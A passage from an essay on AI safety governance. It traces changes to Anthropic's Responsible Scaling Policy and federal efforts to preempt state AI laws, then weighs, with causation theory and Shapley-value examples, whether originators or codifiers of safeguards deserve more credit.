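| February 2026 | Pause depends on competitors; risk reports added | Collective action problem | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |

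The clauses about competitors became more entrenched. They grew from an emergency exception in 2023 into a broader footnote and then into a separate appendix, which was still in the contents of the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The rest of the record is mixed, and most of the looser rules came with a plausible technical reason. Because Anthropic wrote both the rules and the reasons, a researcher would need to compare the reasons with outside events.

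The timing of a change can also mislead readers about the reason for it. The exclusion of insiders came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the security standard. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported at that launch that the company had also abandoned its early promise to define the next safety level first. A company under pressure to release a model might well loosen a rule just beforehand, but preparing a release is also when its staff would discover that a rule was badly designed.

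These small changes fit the idea of normalization better than the large change of February 2026. Vaughan's engineers drifted without noticing, whereas Anthropic announced that it was lowering its commitment and invited people to argue about it. Six changes at one company are far too few to settle the question.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can preempt state laws by passing a federal statute that replaces them or prevents states from enforcing them. An early attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By December, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* was reporting a renewed push for preemption. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state statute by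 itself.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave laws about the use of AI alone, according to Roll Call. Trahan's office said that California's law on training-data summaries, which xAI had sued to stop, would be preempted, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new federal standards. The draft itself does not distinguish between "preempted" and "federalized" laws.

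Much of the content of the state laws would survive in the draft. Like S.B. 53, it requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it uses the same figures to define a large developer and a catastrophic risk. Its maximum fine of $1 million per day could be much higher than California's. The definitions would outlast the state laws, as happened with Biden's order.

Opponents worried more about what states could no longer add. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Safety groups that had campaigned for new rules were now defending existing ones, a role similar to that of Bloomfield's antipreneurs. They also had the antipreneurs' advantage, since Congress must act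 before anything changes.

No federal statute had displaced the state laws by early December 2026. If Congress passed the June draft, its main effect would probably be to block measures that states have not yet adopted. California's plans for independent testing during training and for emergency shutdown concern how companies develop models, so the state might have to wait three years to enact them.

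## Whether proposing or binding counts for more

The threshold of 10^26 operations outlived Biden's order because state legislators had copied it, which suggests that a safeguard's designers have the more lasting influence. But Anthropic was able to withdraw its promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it, so a safeguard may give little protection until somebody makes it binding.

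### The argument for originators

1. A law can require a safeguard only if somebody has already worked out a practice for it to refer to.
2. The originator's design choices persist in the law.
3. Whoever supplies most of a safeguard's design makes the main contribution to it.
4. So the originator makes the main contribution.

Premise 1, that a law needs an existing practice, is too strong. A statute has to specify what developers must do, but its drafters can decide that themselves, as they did for yearly audits. Even S.B. 53 doesn't really depend on its clause about system cards and model cards, because the act lists what a transparency report must contain, and the list would be the same without the clause.

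Premise 2, that the design persists, is about half true of the model card. California kept the public format that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, but not their results by group. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the public format is a difference from the EU's rules. For high-risk systems, the EU did roughly the reverse, keeping the results by group but not the public format.

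The most serious objection to premise 3 is that a design can be important and still be easy to replace. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. At least four other groups proposed standard documents for AI in 2018, so lawmakers would probably have found a template without Mitchell and colleagues.

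A defender of originators can reply that a different template would have led to a different safeguard. IBM's FactSheet had main headings for safety and security, and a law based on it might have required more information about both. This seems right, but it would give Mitchell and colleagues credit for the safeguard's form and much less for its existence.

### The argument for codifiers

1. A company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes costly.
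2. Only a binding rule reaches companies that refuse.
3. A safeguard protects people only as far as developers have to follow it.
4. So the protection is the codifier's contribution.

Premise 1, that companies can drop voluntary practices, is true, but law differs from voluntary practice less than it seems to. Under S.B. 53, a developer can still loosen its own framework and has to justify the change only if it is a "material modification". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the act doesn't define that term, so a developer might call a small loosening immaterial and not explain it.

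Premise 2, that only a binding rule reaches refusers, also needs to be qualified somewhat. Peer criticism may have been enough to make xAI publish its Grok 4 card, but it works only on companies that care about it. Statutes also have limits. In the findings of S.B. 53, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass more laws.

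A statute can bind companies, but it can also impose duties on officials that no company could create by volunteering. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists several such duties that begin by January 2027. For example, the state's Office of Emergency Services must issue anonymised incident reports every year, and the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports.

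Premise 3, which ties protection to compulsion, is the weakest step. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 when no statute required it, and it took steps against some of the harms they described. A binding rule can also protect hardly anybody, as with the duty to publish a developer's web address and the languages its model supports. California's legislature itself wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

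Defenders of codifiers can answer that the main worry was always the careless developer. One such frontier developer could cause a disaster even if all the others avoided it, and a law is the surest way to reach that developer. This is a good answer, but it credits codifiers only with the protection that reluctant developers would not have provided without a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, makes a similarly limited claim when it says that compulsory transparency "holds developers to safety commitments", since somebody must have made those commitments first.

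### Causes that work together

Both arguments can be largely right, because one is about who designed a practice and the other is about who made it compulsory. They seem to conflict because we tend to assume that giving one party more credit leaves less for the other. Work on causation in law gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

In 1959 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that an act contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary member of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for that outcome. Gardner, in *Causation in the Law*, explains why this test works better than asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose two hunters shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. The victim would have died even if only one of them had fired, so by the simpler test neither hunter killed him. By Hart and Honoré's test both did, because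 each shot is a necessary part of a sufficient set that excludes the other shot. By the same test, Mitchell and colleagues could have contributed to the laws on documentation even if another group was ready to take their place.

Common-law courts don't usually divide causal responsibility into shares. By default, anyone who contributed substantially is fully responsible, whatever others did. Gardner also questions whether contributions come out of a fixed total. If A pays B to shoot somebody, B's contribution to the death seems the same as if A didn't exist. Similarly, a template doesn't contribute less because a legislature later requires people to use it.

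These cases are about blame, and credit may need tighter limits. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the law*, which predates Gardner's, Honoré points out that without some limit, a student's success in an exam would equally be the achievement of the parents, teachers, doctor and grant-giver who made it possible. Hart and Honoré's limit was that a later deliberate act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and the outcome.

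Applied strictly to AI safeguards, this limit would give the legislature all the credit, since it acted last and on purpose. But Gardner suggests that people are more readily held responsible for what they gave others a reason to do than for what they gave them an opportunity to do. Researchers who publish a template and argue for its use have given lawmakers a reason, so their work probably still counts as a cause of the law.

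### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a safeguard is worth 1 if somebody proposes it and somebody makes it binding, and 0 otherwise. Without the actual originator, another would have appeared with probability 0.8. Without the actual codifier, another would have appeared with probability 0.3. The expected losses from removing each are

originator: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

codifier: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

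The codifier looks three and a half times as important only because codifiers are harder to replace in this example. The losses sum to 0.9, so they aren't shares of the whole. If neither party could be replaced, removing either would cause a loss of 1, and the losses would sum to 2, twice the safeguard's value. If both were certain to be replaced, both losses would be 0 and neither party would get any credit.

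The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives shares that add up to the total. It averages what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. If neither party has a replacement, the first to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each party gets one half.

With replacements, we also need the probability that the safeguard would have existed without either actual party. If the two replacements appear independently, this is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The Shapley shares are then

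originator: ½ × (0.3 − 0.24) + ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.13

codifier: ½ × (0.8 − 0.24) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63.

They sum to 0.76. The other 0.24 is the probability that the safeguard would have come about without the two parties, so it belongs to neither.

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, instead measures how close each cause came to being enough by itself. In a rough application to this example, the originator alone would have led to the safeguard with probability 0.3 and the codifier alone with probability 0.8. Dividing each figure by their sum gives 0.27 for the originator and 0.73 for the codifier.

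| Measure | Originator | Codifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if removed, no replacements | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, no replacements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss if removed, with replacements | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value, with replacements | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Kaiserman's measure, with replacements | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |

The equal split also depends on an extra assumption. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, study how courts could divide damages among several wrongdoers. They require that each wrongdoer pay at least the harm they would have caused alone, and at most the harm they added to what the others caused. When every act was necessary for the harm, any split meets these conditions, even one that makes a single wrongdoer pay everything. Equal shares follow only from a further rule that equal contributors should pay equally,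 and a judge may depart from that rule if one wrongdoer was more at fault.

Ferey and Dehez also consider harm that grows in stages. If one person causes damage d₁ and a second person aggravates it by d₂, then under the Shapley value the first pays d₁ + ½d₂ and the second pays ½d₂. The same calculation can be applied to a benefit. Suppose that voluntary use of a safeguard is already worth 0.4, that a law adds 0.6, and that neither the originator nor the codifier could be replaced. The originator then gets the larger share, 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the codifier gets 0.3.

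The ranking therefore depends heavily on the value assigned to a safeguard before it becomes law. Zero is clearly too low for model documentation, since almost every leading developer published model cards voluntarily. It is more accurate for yearly audits, which hardly any developer had tried.

Shares also depend on how we count the parties. Sempere imagines a charity that sends reminders about a government's vaccination programme. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten bodies that were all necessary. Similarly, if we count California's Assembly, Senate and governor as three parties to a statute instead of one, the originator's share in the case without replacements falls from a half to a quarter.

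### The case for refusing to rank

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, use their own paper to argue against such rankings. One author might have the guiding idea but do little work, another might spend the most hours on tasks anyone could have done, and a third might write most of the words. Who contributed more depends on whether we count ideas, hours or words. Baron and colleagues call it "invidious" to single out one measure as the true one, because none is more important for every purpose.

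Combining the measures doesn't solve the problem. Baron and colleagues rely on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that no method of merging several rankings into one can meet a few modest conditions in every case. Two of these conditions are that a cause that ranks above another on every measure must also rank above it overall, and that no single measure may always decide the result. The theorem needs at least three things to rank, so it doesn't rule out comparing only an originator and a codifier, but it does apply once we add the people who did the persuading.

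Even two causes can be hard to compare. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio gives the example of a bean dish. Black beans make up much of it, but any beans would do, while the small amount of cilantro is irreplaceable. She concludes that it makes no sense to ask which ingredient contributed more overall. The nine sections of a model card may be like the beans, and the short clause that lets a state fine a developer like the cilantro.

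*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) defends the view that causation comes in degrees, and reviews experiments in which people grade causes quite consistently. If winning a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people give more credit to the six, which was less likely. For the same reason, they would probably give codifiers more credit than proposers wherever laws are rarer than proposals. That may explain why the argument for codifiers is appealing, but it doesn't show that codifiers deserve more credit.

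Illari and colleagues don't think there has to be one correct measure of degrees of causation. Scientists often have to choose which of dozens of causes to act on, so several conflicting measures can all be useful. A charity choosing between a new template and a campaign for a law should likewise ask which is scarcer now, regardless of which was scarcer in 2018. But Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. We can therefore compare originators and codifiers for a particular purpose without ranking them overall.

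### Four questions in place of one

In practice, anyone who wants to know who produced a safeguard should ask four narrower questions, each with its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who specified it? | The earliest text that others could follow, and the features that later versions kept |
| Who persuaded others? | Campaigns, positions on bills, and the reasons that adopters gave |
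| Who bound developers to it? | The date a rule took effect, the penalty and the enforcer |
| Who extended it? | Later laws, contracts or platform rules that reached companies not already covered |

Codifiers do both the binding and the extending, but it helps to separate the two because later codifiers usually have an easier job. California had to write a new bill after a veto, whereas Illinois could copy much of California's text. An extender can still specify something new, as Illinois did when it added audits.

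Both arguments leave out the people who do the persuading. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of S.B. 53 lists support from Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it. If the bill would have failed without its supporters, persuasion was as necessary as proposing and binding, and dividing the credit equally would give each role a third.

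Some names also belong in more than one row. For example, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy and two years later supported the California bill that made such frameworks compulsory.
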